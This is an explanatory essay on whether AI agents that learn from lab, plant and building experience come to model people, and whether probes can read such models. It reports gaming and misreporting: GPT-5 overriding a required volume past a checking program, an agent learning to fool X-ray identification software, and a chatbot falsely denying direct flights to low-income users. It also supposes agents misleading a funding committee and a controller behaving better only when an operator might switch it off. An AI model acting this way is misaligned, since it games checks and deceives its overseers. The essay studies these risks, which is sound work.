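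These experiments differ from work in which researchers build a model of others into the system. In *Machine Theory of Mind* (2018), Neil Rabinowitz and colleagues trained specialised components to infer the internal states of other agents. *Interactive Agent Modeling by Learning to Probe* (2018) rewarded an agent for provoking another into revealing new behaviour. *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (2026) described an agent that keeps an explicit probability for each task its teammate might be doing. Such systems show that a model of others can be useful, but they can't show whether one would have developed by itself.

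### Is a model of generic agents a model of people?

Suppose the agent that assigns kitchen jobs now works with a person who is quick at serving and slow with onions. It has never encountered human data. But if it treats her like its artificial partners, it will soon store her speeds and use them to predict which job she will do better, so it will be predicting a particular human's behaviour. Before it worked with her, the agent had the ability to collect such information but contained none about any person.

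A generic model therefore becomes a human model to the extent that it predicts the people the agent meets. By this standard, ordinary self-play often produces a poor human model. When Carroll and colleagues used their self-play agents to predict what people would do in the kitchen, the predictions were much worse than those of the model trained to imitate people. More varied training can produce a better human model. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) found that people playing *Overcooked* follow several conventions, and that an agent trained on deliberately varied conventions had discovered some of the same ones, much as AlphaZero rediscovered popular chess openings.

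A small amount of contact with people might then fill in much of what is missing. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) describes a partner model trained first on simulated agents and then on limited human play. An agent that keeps learning could go through the same two stages, first in simulation and then at work, without anyone planning it.

Still, a generic model is likely to lack much of what worried Kumar and Garrabrant, such as what people approve of and which mistakes they tend to overlook. Agents that all want onion soup can't learn about human tastes from one another. This lack of knowledge offers only limited protection, because some forms of deception don't require knowing anything about people. Programs trained by self-play have beaten top professionals at poker, where good play requires bluffing. They could learn when to bluff from the rules and from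 the fact that the other player couldn't see their cards.

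## Can automated laboratories supply experience without people in it?

Automated laboratories, where robots carry out experiments chosen by software, may teach an agent little about people because it would hardly ever encounter them there. These laboratories also fit Silver and Sutton's plan, because experiments supply grounded rewards. Liam Fedus and Ekin Doğuş Çubuk founded the startup Periodic Labs in 2025 to build AI scientists that learn this way. According to Contrary Research, the research arm of a venture capital firm, the company's slogan is "nature is our RL environment" (RL stands for reinforcement learning).

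### A laboratory run by GPT-5

In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks published detailed results from such a laboratory. Smith, Wong and colleagues, in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, used OpenAI's language model GPT-5 to look for a cheaper way of making proteins without living cells. The method mixes DNA for the protein with the contents of burst bacteria and various chemicals. The test protein glows green, so its brightness shows how much of it a mixture has made. The loop works as follows:

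1. GPT-5 designs a plate of 78 mixtures, with four copies of each, and explains its choices in a notebook.
2. A program checks that the robots can make the mixtures.
3. The robots dispense the ingredients and usually leave the plate at 30 °C for 20 hours.
4. An instrument measures the glow, and software converts it into grams of protein per litre.
5. GPT-5 reads the results, looks for patterns and designs more plates.

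The robots tested about 29,500 mixtures on 480 plates, in six rounds over six months. The best mixture made the protein for $422 a gram, 40% less than the $698 that another group had recently reported. However, the $422 figure comes from tests that staff ran by hand in small tubes. In the robots' plates, the same mixture made about a tenth as much protein per litre, probably because less oxygen reached it.

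It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from GPT-5's own experiments. Before the fourth round, the researchers improved the DNA and the bacterial extract. They also gave GPT-5 internet access, more detailed data and the other group's paper. Results then improved sharply, but any of these changes could have been the cause. Smith and colleagues don't describe retraining GPT-5 between rounds, so the "update" in this loop seems to have been new data given to an unchanged network. But they argue that a laboratory like theirs produces enough data for reinforcement learning. All of them have worked for OpenAI or Ginkgo, which paid for the research.

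### The A-Lab's disputed compounds

The A-Lab in Berkeley, California, makes inorganic powders by mixing ingredients and heating them. In *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023) gave it 58 target compounds that calculations had predicted would be stable. Language models proposed recipes based on published ones, and robots carried them out. Software then examined how each powder scattered X-rays, which depends on its crystal structure, and used the results to choose what to try next. The researchers claimed that the A-Lab made 41 new compounds in 17 days.

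Other scientists doubted that the X-ray patterns were clear enough to identify the compounds, and that the compounds were new. In their *Author Correction*, Szymanski and colleagues explained that they had meant new to the A-Lab's software, not necessarily to science. They dropped one compound because it had been in the training data by mistake. They checked the other 40 by hand, confirmed 36 and found the evidence for four inconclusive. The paper's original title was *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*, and the corrected version replaces "novel" with "inorganic".

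Most of the results held up, but the dispute exposes a weakness in the idea of a grounded reward. The A-Lab's software inferred which compound was present from an X-ray pattern. An agent rewarded for the software's identifications would have received as much reward for the four doubtful powders as for the others, and with enough practice it might have learned to make powders that the software misidentifies. It could do this without knowing anything about people, because it would only have to fool the software.

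### Where people enter the loop

People played a part in both laboratories, and their actions could affect the learner by changing what it observed or what scores its results received.

| People's role | OpenAI and Ginkgo | A-Lab | Does it reach the learner? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of target | Chose the protein and the aim of making it cheaply | Chose the 58 compounds | Yes, as its instructions |
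| Prior knowledge | Wrote the text GPT-5 was trained on and the paper it read later | Wrote the published recipes | Yes, in its weights or its data |
| Loading and repair | Prepared and loaded supplies, and replaced solutions that dispensed badly | Clear jams and spills | Only through effects on the results |
| Approval | Wrote the robots' procedures and the rules for a valid plate | Decide what to test next | Yes, by limiting which experiments it sees |
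| Definition of success | Chose cost per gram and fixed the price of each ingredient | Chose how to identify a compound, and later rechecked the results | The automatic score does, but the recheck doesn't |

The entries for repair and approval at the A-Lab describe current practice. Sisson (2026) reports in *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed* that when a rack jams at night, the system alerts a sleeping graduate student, who can log in, look through the laboratory's cameras and try to fix it. The robots depend on her, but information about who she is or how soon she'll wake up doesn't help the software that plans the experiments, as long as its reward is the purity of a powder.

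The choice of target also gives the learner very little information about people. "Make this protein for less money" implies that somebody wants cheap protein, but GPT-5 can work toward that goal without information about why. Smith and colleagues used a fixed price list, so the prices gave GPT-5 no reason to predict what suppliers would do.

A learner can also exploit gaps in the rules without modelling whoever wrote them, just as it can exploit gaps in a software test. In one design, GPT-5 tried to override the required volume of a basic ingredient to make room for others. The checking program missed this, and the wells ended up overfull. The researchers then changed the program.

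### What does the learning?

How much a laboratory can teach its software about people also depends on what sort of software it is. Bayesian optimisation, a standard method for tuning experiments, is about the simplest case. For each combination of settings x, such as a temperature and a ratio of ingredients, it keeps a predicted result μ(x) and a measure of its uncertainty σ(x). In one common version, it next tests the combination with the highest value of

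μ(x) + κσ(x)

where κ determines how strongly it favours settings it is unsure about. Suppose it predicts a purity of 60%, give or take 2 points, at 800 °C, and 55%, give or take 10, at 900 °C. With κ = 1, the two settings score 62 and 65, so it tries 900 °C. If the powder turns out to be 70% pure, the program raises its predictions for 900 °C and for temperatures close to it.

This program can represent only how purity depends on temperature and ratio. If a technician grinds the powder badly every Friday, the program treats the bad results as noise. With the day of the week as another input, it could learn the aggregate pattern that Friday's samples are worse. With the technician's name, it could learn to predict how well that individual does his job, but it still couldn't represent what he wants or believes. Because designers choose the inputs, they can decide quite precisely how much such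 a program could learn about people.

Information about people may enter an automated laboratory's data unnoticed. From the fourth round onwards, Smith and colleagues gave GPT-5 each plate's actual incubation time, which sometimes rose from 20 hours to 30 when the laboratory was busy. The times therefore carried some information about when other people were using the robots. GPT-5 had a good reason to consider them, because longer incubation can change how much protein a mixture makes, but it had no reason to work out who else was using the robots.

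Unlike Bayesian optimisation, GPT-5 already had a detailed model of people from pretraining. Pretraining also supplied some of its knowledge of chemistry, which was obviously useful. GPT-5 had suggested several of the ingredients behind the other group's savings before anyone showed it that group's paper. It is much less clear that its knowledge of people helped.

GPT-5 produced more designs than the robots could test, so in the first three rounds a second language model, playing a senior scientist, criticised and scored them, and the researchers used the scores to choose which to test. In the next two rounds they chose at random from the designs that had passed the automatic checks, and costs kept falling. High-scoring designs also weren't clearly better than low-scoring ones. Imitating a scientist's judgement may therefore have added little, though other changes in the fourth round make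 it hard to be sure. In the last round, the researchers switched to process-based feedback, grading GPT-5's reasoning against criteria from human experts.

Periodic Labs released its first model, Neon, in September 2026, according to 机器之心's *ChatGPT共同创造者Liam Fedus：数学之后，AI该去实验室了* (2026), a Chinese report on an interview with Fedus. The company trained Neon, which has about a trillion adjustable weights, on data from its own laboratory to interpret X-ray patterns, the task at the centre of the A-Lab dispute. Periodic says Neon does better than OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a test the company built, but no one else has reported this result.

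Fedus also said that a measurement is of little use to a model without its context, such as what the scientist was trying to find out and whether the result counted as a failure. Periodic tried having its scientists wear cameras, which they didn't much like, and now collects voice notes and laboratory notebooks instead. A model trained on these records could learn how particular scientists think and what they tend to overlook. The company built its laboratory to get data that human writing doesn't contain, but it now also records its scientists' words to make sense of that data.

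### When does predicting people start to pay?

Someone might expect an agent to have no use for predicting people as long as it works on a single recipe, because the path from recipe to protein runs only through robots and chemicals. But in its notebook GPT-5 kept suggesting ingredients that the laboratory didn't have. The researchers asked it to rank its suggestions, bought the ones that were for sale and added them to its list. Several of them ended up in the best mixtures. There was therefore a second path:

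notebook → researchers' decision → new ingredients → cost per gram

If a reinforcement learning agent had been in GPT-5's place, it could have earned more reward by learning which arguments persuade researchers to buy things. The advantage would probably have been small, because the researchers seem to have bought nearly everything they could, and an agent gains little from predicting people who always say yes. Predicting people is more useful when they refuse some requests and their answers depend on what the agent asks for or how it asks.

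When an AI system also chooses the research topic, more of these decisions become part of the automated process. R&D World's *OpenAI and Molecule.one report a near-autonomous AI chemist* describes a later project in which OpenAI's GPT-5.4 proposed working on a reaction that drug chemists use but find unreliable, and suggested that a mild oxidant would improve it. Maria, an AI system built by Molecule.one, planned the experiments and ran 10,080 reactions in an automated laboratory. The average yield rose from 16.6% to 25.2%. When chemists repeated the reaction by hand on 14 pairs of ingredients, yields were higher for 11 of them.

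The instruments could measure these yields without anyone's opinion, but they couldn't show whether the topic was a good choice. People wrote the prompts, corrected some procedures and gave the final go-ahead. Four outside chemists then judged whether the result was new enough to publish. A literature search can largely settle whether an idea is new, but whether it deserves months of work depends on what other chemists need. An agent rewarded for choosing topics that chemists value would therefore have to learn something about chemists. An agent rewarded only for the number of reactions it improved could avoid this, but it might spend months on reactions nobody uses.

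By the time an agent has to obtain its own equipment and money, predicting people pays directly. Suppose a committee allocates furnace time. One project would earn the agent 10 points of reward on average, but the committee approves only 20% of projects like it. Another would earn 4 points, and the committee approves 80% of those. The expected rewards from applying are

0.2 × 10 = 2 and 0.8 × 4 = 3.2

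so an agent that ignores the committee will apply for the wrong project. It would do better still if it could describe the first project in a way that raised the chance of approval to 50%, because the expected reward would then be 5. The new description might be clearer, or it might be misleading.

Because the agent's reward depends on the experiment's result, it earns nothing by talking the committee into funding a hopeless project. This gives it a reason to be right about the chemistry, but not to be fair to the other projects that need the furnace. If the agent is also rewarded for journal acceptance, it has less reason to be right, because reviewers usually decide before anyone has repeated the work. The A-Lab's 41 compounds passed peer review before outside researchers found the problems.

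A laboratory could keep these decisions away from the agent by leaving them to its human staff, but talking to people takes time. *Agentic AI Bot Helps Scientists Speak to Robots, Speed up Experiments* describes how a scientist and an engineer at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) in the United States could spend weeks working out how a robot should carry out one experiment. PNNL has built a language-model agent to translate the scientist's request into instructions for the robot. To do this well, the agent has to work out what the scientist meant. Laboratories that want to go faster will therefore be tempted to automate the steps where an agent benefits from knowing about people.

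### The limits of slow experiments

Physical experiments are also very slow compared with the tasks on which reinforcement learning has done best. At the rate Smith and colleagues achieved, testing one mixture for every proof AlphaProof generated would take about 1,700 years. Alloy experiments can be even slower. Radical AI, a New York company, can make and measure more than 25 alloys a day, according to *How Radical AI is building a self-driving materials lab* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026).

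More robots would allow more experiments but wouldn't shorten the wait for each one. If a mixture needs 20 hours, an agent that waits for each result before choosing its next experiment can complete at most 438 rounds in a year, and Smith and colleagues completed six in six months. Zitnik (2026) adds in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* that each test in biomedical research settles only part of the question. Some of those tests take place in clinics. An agent that learned from them would have to allow for patients who skip their pills, so its observations would again include people, as the subjects of its research.

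According to Periodic's launch statement, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AI Scientists in the Lab* (2025), a single experiment can produce gigabytes of data. That much data helps an agent that learns to predict everything its instruments record. But even a detailed X-ray pattern of one powder doesn't show what would have happened at another temperature.

With so few rounds of feedback, developers have even more reason than usual to start with a language model, so the agent enters the laboratory with knowledge of people. Physics simulators might remove the need for a language model. Periodic already combines simulations with language models and laboratory work. An agent might instead learn basic chemistry in simulation, without human text, and use real experiments only to correct the simulator's mistakes.

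Even then, what it learned might not carry over to much else. Smith and colleagues tried one of their best mixtures on twelve other proteins. It produced detectable amounts of nine, but only six showed up in a standard laboratory test. According to Contrary Research, Periodic's founders say they don't yet know how well a model trained on superconductors will do with magnets, let alone with something as different as fluid flow. If transfer is weak, laboratory experience will mostly produce specialized models, and a company that wants a more general AI scientist will probably still have to start with a language model.

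## Can industrial plants supply experience without people in it?

Energy consumption is one of Silver and Sutton's examples of a grounded reward, and an agent can lower a plant's energy bill without asking anyone's opinion. It also gets feedback within minutes or even milliseconds, much sooner than in most laboratories. But people choose a plant's targets and raw materials, work in the buildings it cools, and can usually switch the agent off. How much the agent gains from learning about these people varies a lot between plants.

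### Plasma in a tokamak

People can hardly disturb a running tokamak. This ring-shaped machine uses magnetic fields to hold plasma, an extremely hot, electrically charged gas, and may one day produce power by nuclear fusion. In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (2022), Degrave, Felici and colleagues trained a controller for TCV, a research tokamak in Lausanne. Ten thousand times a second, the controller reads 72 magnetic sensors and the currents in 19 coils, then sets each coil's voltage. Its training reward depended on how close the plasma's position, shape and current were to their targets. In an experiment that lasted about a second, the typical error in the plasma's shape was 0.75 cm, within the researchers' target of 2 cm.

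People chose the targets, and a conventional controller formed the plasma before handing over to the learned one. Nothing the learned controller had to predict depended on anyone's behaviour. It still learned useful physics. When the researchers specified only a position and current, it also made the plasma rounder, which removes a vertical instability.

Later experiments extended the method to other machines. In *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning*, Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues (2025) controlled 18 coils on a tokamak in San Diego for up to a few seconds at a time. Their better controllers kept the plasma's shape within about 1.5 cm of its target. In *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak*, Xing, Ma and colleagues (August 2026) reported more than ten experiments on a Chinese machine. In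 seven representative experiments, the plasma's height was typically within 1 to 5 mm of its target, about as accurate as with the standard controller, and the coil did less work.

Staff at the San Diego machine sometimes rewire its coils between experiments to produce a new plasma shape. A controller could in principle learn to anticipate the rewiring, but Subbotin and colleagues trained each controller for a single wiring arrangement, so it didn't need to.

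These controllers learned in simulators. Degrave and colleagues ran theirs on the real tokamak without changing its weights. That controller's success is good evidence that a controller can do a hard physical job without a model of humans, but weaker evidence about learning from real-world experience, because it did not learn from the real machine.

### Valves in a chemical plant

A chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, distils butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber. To separate it from substances with similar boiling points, the plant must keep the liquid in a tall column at a steady level. Operators used to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes to hold that level while using as much waste heat as possible, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*.

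The control company Yokogawa and the plant's owner gave this job to a reinforcement learning system, which reads the plant's sensors and sets both valves. It was designed to keep the level steady and produce good butadiene while using little energy. An academic who helped develop the algorithm said that designers should build their knowledge of process control into the reward. In early 2022, the system ran the valves for 35 days with people only monitoring it (Yokogawa, 2022). The plant adopted it permanently after nearly a year of trials. Yokogawa (2023) reports that it used 40% less steam than manual control, and Control Global reports that it has run for more than four years.

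These claims come from companies with an interest in the system, and Yokogawa sponsored Control Global's report. The 40% figure also compares the system with earlier manual operation, not with a conventional controller run on alternate days. But four years of routine use is good evidence that the system works.

People disturb the column more than they disturb a plasma. The composition of the raw material changes daily, and maintenance crews modify the equipment. The controller can respond to these changes without knowing who caused them.

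It too learned in a simulator, which engineers had built from plant data. For the next six months, operators reviewed its recommendations and manually entered the ones they accepted. It got direct control only after that, within fixed limits and alongside the plant's usual alarms and safety systems.

### Cooling data centres and buildings

Evans and Gao reported the best-known result in industrial control in *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (2016). Their neural networks, trained on records from thousands of sensors, predicted a data centre's energy efficiency, temperature and pressure, and recommended settings for the cooling equipment. Managers decided whether to follow each recommendation (MIT Technology Review, *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI*, 2018). Evans and Gao claimed a consistent 40% cut in the energy used for cooling, but the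 graph they published covers one "typical" day.

By 2018, a new version was adjusting the equipment directly every five minutes. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reported average energy savings of about 30% compared with past performance, up from 12% nine months earlier. Operators could take back control at any time.

It is unclear whether Google's system used reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) doesn't count it as such without a public primary source showing that it was more than predictive control. However, in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, a group that includes DeepMind and Google staff, describe their own algorithm as similar to Google's. Either kind of system could learn about people from the data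 it collects, so the label matters little here.

Luo and colleagues also ran much better tests, at a plant that cooled several university buildings and at a complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. Their controller read 50 measurements, such as water temperatures and flow rates, and chose 12 settings every five minutes. Its reward was the negative of the energy used, subject to limits that kept occupants comfortable. For three months, it alternated daily with a conventional controller, and the researchers compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and demand for cooling. Their controller saved about 9% at the university and 13% at the complex. These savings are smaller than Google's, but Luo and colleagues had improved the conventional controllers before the comparison.

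Unlike the fusion and chemical controllers, this one learned on the real system, retraining every day on the latest data. The researchers had no accurate simulator. Luo and colleagues explain that a building's heat is hard to model because it comes from a mixture of sources, including sunlight, lighting, computers and the occupants' bodies. Demand also changes more often than in a data centre because people come and go. The controller that learned most from real experience also had the most people around it, perhaps because simulating a building well requires simulating what its occupants do.

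Even so, the controller probably learned very little about the building's occupants. It measured the total heat load, not who was inside, and predicted only 15 minutes ahead. Over such a short time, the current load gives it most of the information it needs to predict.

### An office's weekly pattern

A controller that plans further ahead can save energy by learning when people will arrive. Suppose it cools an office for a hundred people. At six in the morning, it sees the outdoor temperature, the current heat load and the time. It can cool the building immediately, which uses 70 kWh, or wait. If the office fills up, waiting uses 90 kWh because the air outside is warmer by then. If the office stays empty, waiting uses no energy. The controller can't predict which will happen from the heat load at six, since nobody has arrived yet.

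If the office is open five days a week, the controller's weekly energy use depends on when it cools early:

| When it cools early | Energy used in a week |
|---|---|
| Never | 5 × 90 = 450 kWh |
| Every day | 7 × 70 = 490 kWh |
| Only on weekdays | 5 × 70 = 350 kWh |

A controller given the hour but not the day does best by never cooling early. One that is also given the day can learn to cool early only on weekdays, and uses 22% less energy. It learns only an aggregate pattern, so it would do equally well if the company replaced all hundred employees with people who kept the same hours.

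Now suppose the controller can also read people's calendars. An accountant comes in on half of all weekdays, and her calendar shows which days. Knowing this is almost no help to the controller, because one person in a hundred hardly changes the load and the controller can only cool the whole building.

A person's calendar becomes useful when the controller can cool her room separately. Suppose she comes in on half of weekdays, and cooling the room early uses 0.7 kWh, while waiting uses 0.9 kWh if she comes and nothing if she doesn't. Without her calendar, the controller should wait, which uses an average of 0.45 kWh per weekday. With it, the controller can cool early only on the days she comes, which uses an average of 0.35 kWh. The saving is only 0.1 kWh for one room, but a hundred such rooms would save 10 kWh a day. Predicting each person's behaviour therefore becomes worthwhile when the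 controller has both the calendars and separate control of the rooms, although neither helps much alone.

A different reward could have a similar effect. Suppose the building's manager subtracts points for every complaint about the temperature. Some people complain at 24 °C, while others put up with 27 °C in silence. The controller would gain from learning who complains, and could save energy by leaving the quiet people too hot. If it could also send messages, it might learn which messages stop people from complaining.

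Researchers have already tried reinforcement learning in settings small enough for one person's habits to matter. Luo and colleagues cite one experiment in a single office room and another on the hot water tanks and heat pumps of 20 houses. A house's demand for hot water at seven in the morning may depend on whether two particular people shower. A controller that predicts that demand well is also predicting what they will do, even if it stores only a daily profile of water use.

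### Power grids and traffic

A power grid depends on the choices of millions of people, but a grid controller may have less reason to model any one of them than a domestic water heater does. Suppose each household uses 1 kW on average at a certain hour, with a typical variation of 1 kW, and households vary independently. N households then use N kW on average, with a typical variation of √N kW. The variation is as large as the average for one household, but only 0.1% of the average for a million households (1,000 kW out of 1,000,000 kW).

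Households don't vary their electricity use independently. They all turn on heaters in cold weather, and many put the kettle on at half-time in a big football match. A grid controller should learn these patterns, but they are still patterns in total demand. An individual customer is worth predicting only if it is very large, such as an aluminium smelter whose managers decide when to shut down.

Traffic lights also deal with crowds, but drivers respond to them. If a controller gives one street longer green lights, more people may choose that street over the following weeks, and the queues will return. A controller that plans months ahead would therefore benefit from learning how drivers as a group react to its decisions. Knowing who they are would help little unless it could send them individual instructions, for example through a navigation app. It could then benefit from learning which drivers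 follow them.

The number of people around a controller therefore matters less than whether it can treat them individually and whether one person's behaviour noticeably changes its reward.

### When operators can switch the controller off

An operator who can switch off a controller can greatly affect its reward. Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* reports that during the 35-day test at Yokkaichi, operators phoned a colleague several times to ask whether they could stop the AI. They were nervous because it was moving the valves in ways they hadn't thought of.

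If a controller learned from experience like this, its operators' nerves would become part of the dynamics of the plant. Suppose bold settings save 10 units of energy an hour and cautious ones save 6. After each hour of bold settings, there is a 50% chance that the operator will switch the controller off for the rest of an eight-hour shift. The operator always tolerates cautious settings. Over the shift, bold settings save an average of

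10 × (1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … + 0.5⁷) ≈ 20 units,

while cautious ones save 48. A controller that plans one hour ahead will choose bold settings, and one that plans for the whole shift will learn to be cautious. It needs to know only that it often loses control after using bold settings.

If a colleague on the night shift never touches the switch, bold settings will save 80 units at night. The controller would then gain by learning which operator is on duty, and would use its boldest settings under the most tolerant one. This is a simple case of an agent behaving better when someone is more likely to stop it, and the controller needs no camera, language or knowledge of minds to do it.

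A controller could also learn to compensate for smaller interventions. In the trials by Luo and colleagues, one temperature sensor read 2 °F higher than another that measured nearly the same water, and the controller learned to request 47 °F to get 45 °F. If an operator regularly lowered the controller's settings by 2 °F, the controller might likewise learn to add 2 °F. Luo and colleagues already treat the building's management system, which can change an action before it reaches the equipment, as part of the environment.

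The published accounts of the Google, Trane and Yokkaichi systems don't report that any controller learned to anticipate its operators' overrides, and the systems' design makes such learning unlikely. In the trials by Luo and colleagues, for which Trane supplied the conventional controllers, the learning controller looked only 15 minutes ahead and trained only on data from periods when it was in control, so it had little chance to learn the consequences of being switched off. The Yokkaichi controller learned in a simulation of the column. Operators' reactions could still influence it indirectly, because engineers refined the model after operators had reviewed its decisions.

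Some home thermostats change their schedules when their owners keep turning them up or down, because their designers built them to. To test whether an industrial controller would learn to adapt to its operators without being designed to, engineers could have one operator switch it off whenever it chilled the water below a certain temperature, while another never did. If the controller began to chill the water further on the second operator's shifts, it would have learned to predict a difference between the two operators.

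### How far the skills carry over

The algorithms in these plants carry over to new tasks better than the policies they produce. Luo and colleagues used the same algorithm at both sites, but engineers had to choose suitable measurements and set 59 limits on the controller's actions and 24 on the plant's readings. Facility managers could easily recognise unacceptable situations but found it hard to list them all in advance. Sometimes their rules conflicted and left the controller with no permitted action. An agent with a model of the managers might have guessed what they meant.

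Policies often don't carry over even within one machine. The controllers in San Diego, for example, were tied to a single wiring arrangement. In *Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development*, Adishchev, Nurgaliev and colleagues (2026) trained a controller that accepts many combinations of plasma shape, current and density. In 1,024 simulated tests, it brought the plasma into the required type of configuration 86% of the time and held it there until the end 58% of the time. It was trained for only one tokamak and hasn't controlled a real plasma. Staff at Yokkaichi want to use their system in the next stage of rubber production but expect this to be difficult.

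Small networks also limit what these controllers can learn. The TCV policy has only about 266,000 weights because it must choose voltages within 50 millionths of a second. Periodic Labs' Neon has nearly four million times as many.

But these systems seem to be narrow because their designers gave each one a single plant, a few settings and a fixed type of goal, not because there were no people in them. Those design choices also meant the systems had little need to learn about people. Adishchev and colleagues made their controller more flexible by varying its physical targets, without adding people for it to model. Training on many simulated reactors or cooling plants might make controllers more flexible still.

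Selling such a system to many different customers is harder. Luo and colleagues want to deploy theirs in new buildings with less engineering at each one. Besides simulations, they suggest better ways to translate what customers have in mind into terms the agent can use, and more direct human feedback to teach it how to behave. Both would save engineers a lot of work, but they would also give the agent data about what its customers want and approve of.

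## Is a model of people learned from experience harder to read than one learned from text?

A cooling controller that uses bolder settings when a tolerant operator is on duty has learned something about people. Engineers could discover this by swapping the operators, but only if they already suspected it. It would be better to examine the controller's internals and read what it has learned before it does anything worrying. Whether engineers can do this depends partly on how they define "reading".

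Suppose the user of Silver and Sutton's health assistant stops running whenever she is discouraged, and the assistant has learned to send her gentler messages at those times. This knowledge is *decodable* if a probe trained on the assistant's internal activity can detect when she is discouraged. Engineers need labels to train the probe, perhaps from a questionnaire she fills in. The knowledge is *expressible in human concepts* if people can recognise and describe the distinction the assistant makes. It is *stated* if the assistant says, accurately, that it is treating her as discouraged. A system can pass one of these tests and fail another. A probe may, for instance, find the information in an assistant that never mentions it.

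### Categories without names

The worry about learning from experience runs roughly as follows:

1. People have written a great deal about minds, using words such as "discouraged" and "bluffing". A network that learns to predict this text benefits from tracking what the words refer to.
2. An agent that learns only from its own experience benefits from tracking whatever helps it earn reward, whether or not there is a word for it.
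3. The distinctions that help it earn reward may not be the ones people have named.
4. Therefore, the agent may sort people into categories that have no names, and engineers won't know to look for them.

Silver and Sutton concede the general point when they write that such systems may be "harder to interpret".

An example with invented numbers shows how the third premise could be true. Over 200 evenings, the user is discouraged on 60 and has a cold on another 40. On all 100 of these evenings she ignores blunt messages and responds to gentle ones, so the assistant gains nothing by telling a cold from discouragement, and it learns a single category that covers both. A probe for discouragement that relies on this category will be right on 160 of the 200 evenings, or 80%. The assistant is perfectly tracking whether bluntness will fail, but the engineers might conclude that it is tracking discouragement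 imprecisely.

### What probes find in a chatbot

Probes work well on language models when researchers look for things that people often write about. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) looked inside a chatbot version of Meta's Llama 2 for its estimates of a user's age, gender, education and social class. They had language models write 13,900 conversations with invented users, and ended each with the chatbot saying "I think the age of this user is", or the same for another attribute. They trained probes on the chatbot's internal activity at that point. On held-out conversations, the best probes were right 98% of the time about age, 94% about gender, 96% about education and 97% about class.

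To find out whether the chatbot used this information, Chen and colleagues pushed its internal activity towards one kind of user or another and asked it questions whose answers might depend on the user. GPT-4 correctly matched the answers to the users in 93% to 100% of cases, depending on the attribute. In one example, the chatbot had offered both direct and connecting flights to Hawaii, but it claimed that there were no direct flights when the researchers set the user's class to low.

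A user couldn't tell from that answer that the chatbot had estimated their income. A model of people learned from text can therefore be decodable and easy to name even if the chatbot doesn't state it. Asking the chatbot to explain itself wouldn't have helped much, since Chen and colleagues note that language models often give convincing but false accounts of how they reached an answer.

The accuracy figures probably overstate how well the method works, because invented users fit stereotypes. The researchers dropped a "non-binary" category after finding gender identity mixed up with sexual orientation in both the conversations and the probes, so a probe can learn a stereotype instead of the attribute it is named after. The unfinished sentence about the user's age also steers the chatbot towards a human category before the probes read its internal state, and nobody could do this with an agent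 that has no language. But other probes, trained without that sentence, were still right 91% to 96% of the time.

*Persona Vectors* (2025), by a different group, relies on language even more. The researchers began with a written description of a trait, such as sycophancy, and had a model answer questions with and without instructions to show it. The difference between the model's average internal activity in the two cases gives a direction for the trait in the model's own behaviour, not its user's. To do the same with an agent that can't follow written instructions, researchers would have to find or create situations that bring out the trait.

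### What a language model is ready to say

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, tried to separate what a model is ready to put into words from everything else going on inside it. They worked mostly with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. A small change in the activity at one layer of the network affects what the model writes, both immediately and later on. They measured this effect throughout a thousand pieces of text and took the average:

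J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

where h is the activity at the layer in question and h_final is the activity at the last layer, at the same word or a later one. Multiplying the current activity by J and applying the model's own final step gives a score for every word in its vocabulary. High-scoring words are those that the activity would tend to make the model say if the occasion arose. When the researchers told the model to concentrate on citrus fruits while it copied out a sentence about a painting, "orange" came top at several layers, although the sentence contained no fruit.

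They then split the activity associated with a concept into a part that these words could account for and a remainder. The part tied to words typically made up only 6–7% of the total variance, but it had most of the influence on what the model reported. The researchers asked the model to think of, for example, a sport, and then swapped that sport for another inside the network. When they swapped only the part tied to words, the new sport was among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. When they swapped only the remainder, adjusted to the same strength, this happened in 5% of trials.

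The model also used information that it wasn't ready to report. When it had to continue a story set in the past, it chose the right tense, but "past" didn't appear among the high-scoring words. The word appeared only when the researchers asked when the events took place. A model of a user could affect a chatbot's answers in the same way. (The 6–7% is not the share of its *knowledge* that a model can state, and the method misses concepts that have no single word in the vocabulary.)

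This technique needs a system that outputs words. Applied to the linen robot, it would translate internal activity into "chime", "wait" or "turn left". That would show what the robot is inclined to do, but not the things it has learned about the cleaner that make chiming a good idea. With this technique, an agent that has never seen text is clearly harder to read than one trained on text, even if both hold exactly the same information about people.

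### Human concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero learned without human data, so it is a good place to check whether experience alone produces concepts that people recognise. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, tested it for a long list of human chess concepts. Some came from the code that Stockfish uses to evaluate positions, and the researchers wrote another 116 themselves. Each probe predicted the value of a concept from a weighted sum of the activity at one layer, with a penalty that kept most of the weights at zero. For concepts that vary by degree, they scored the probe by

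r² = 1 − (squared error of the probe) / (squared error of always guessing the average)

so that 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing.

Early in AlphaZero's training, probes could barely predict Stockfish's overall score for a position. After 64,000 training steps, r² was above 0.75 by the tenth layer. The researchers also trained probes on the raw board and on random numbers, to check that the probes weren't computing the concepts themselves. A second AlphaZero, trained from scratch, developed much the same concepts.

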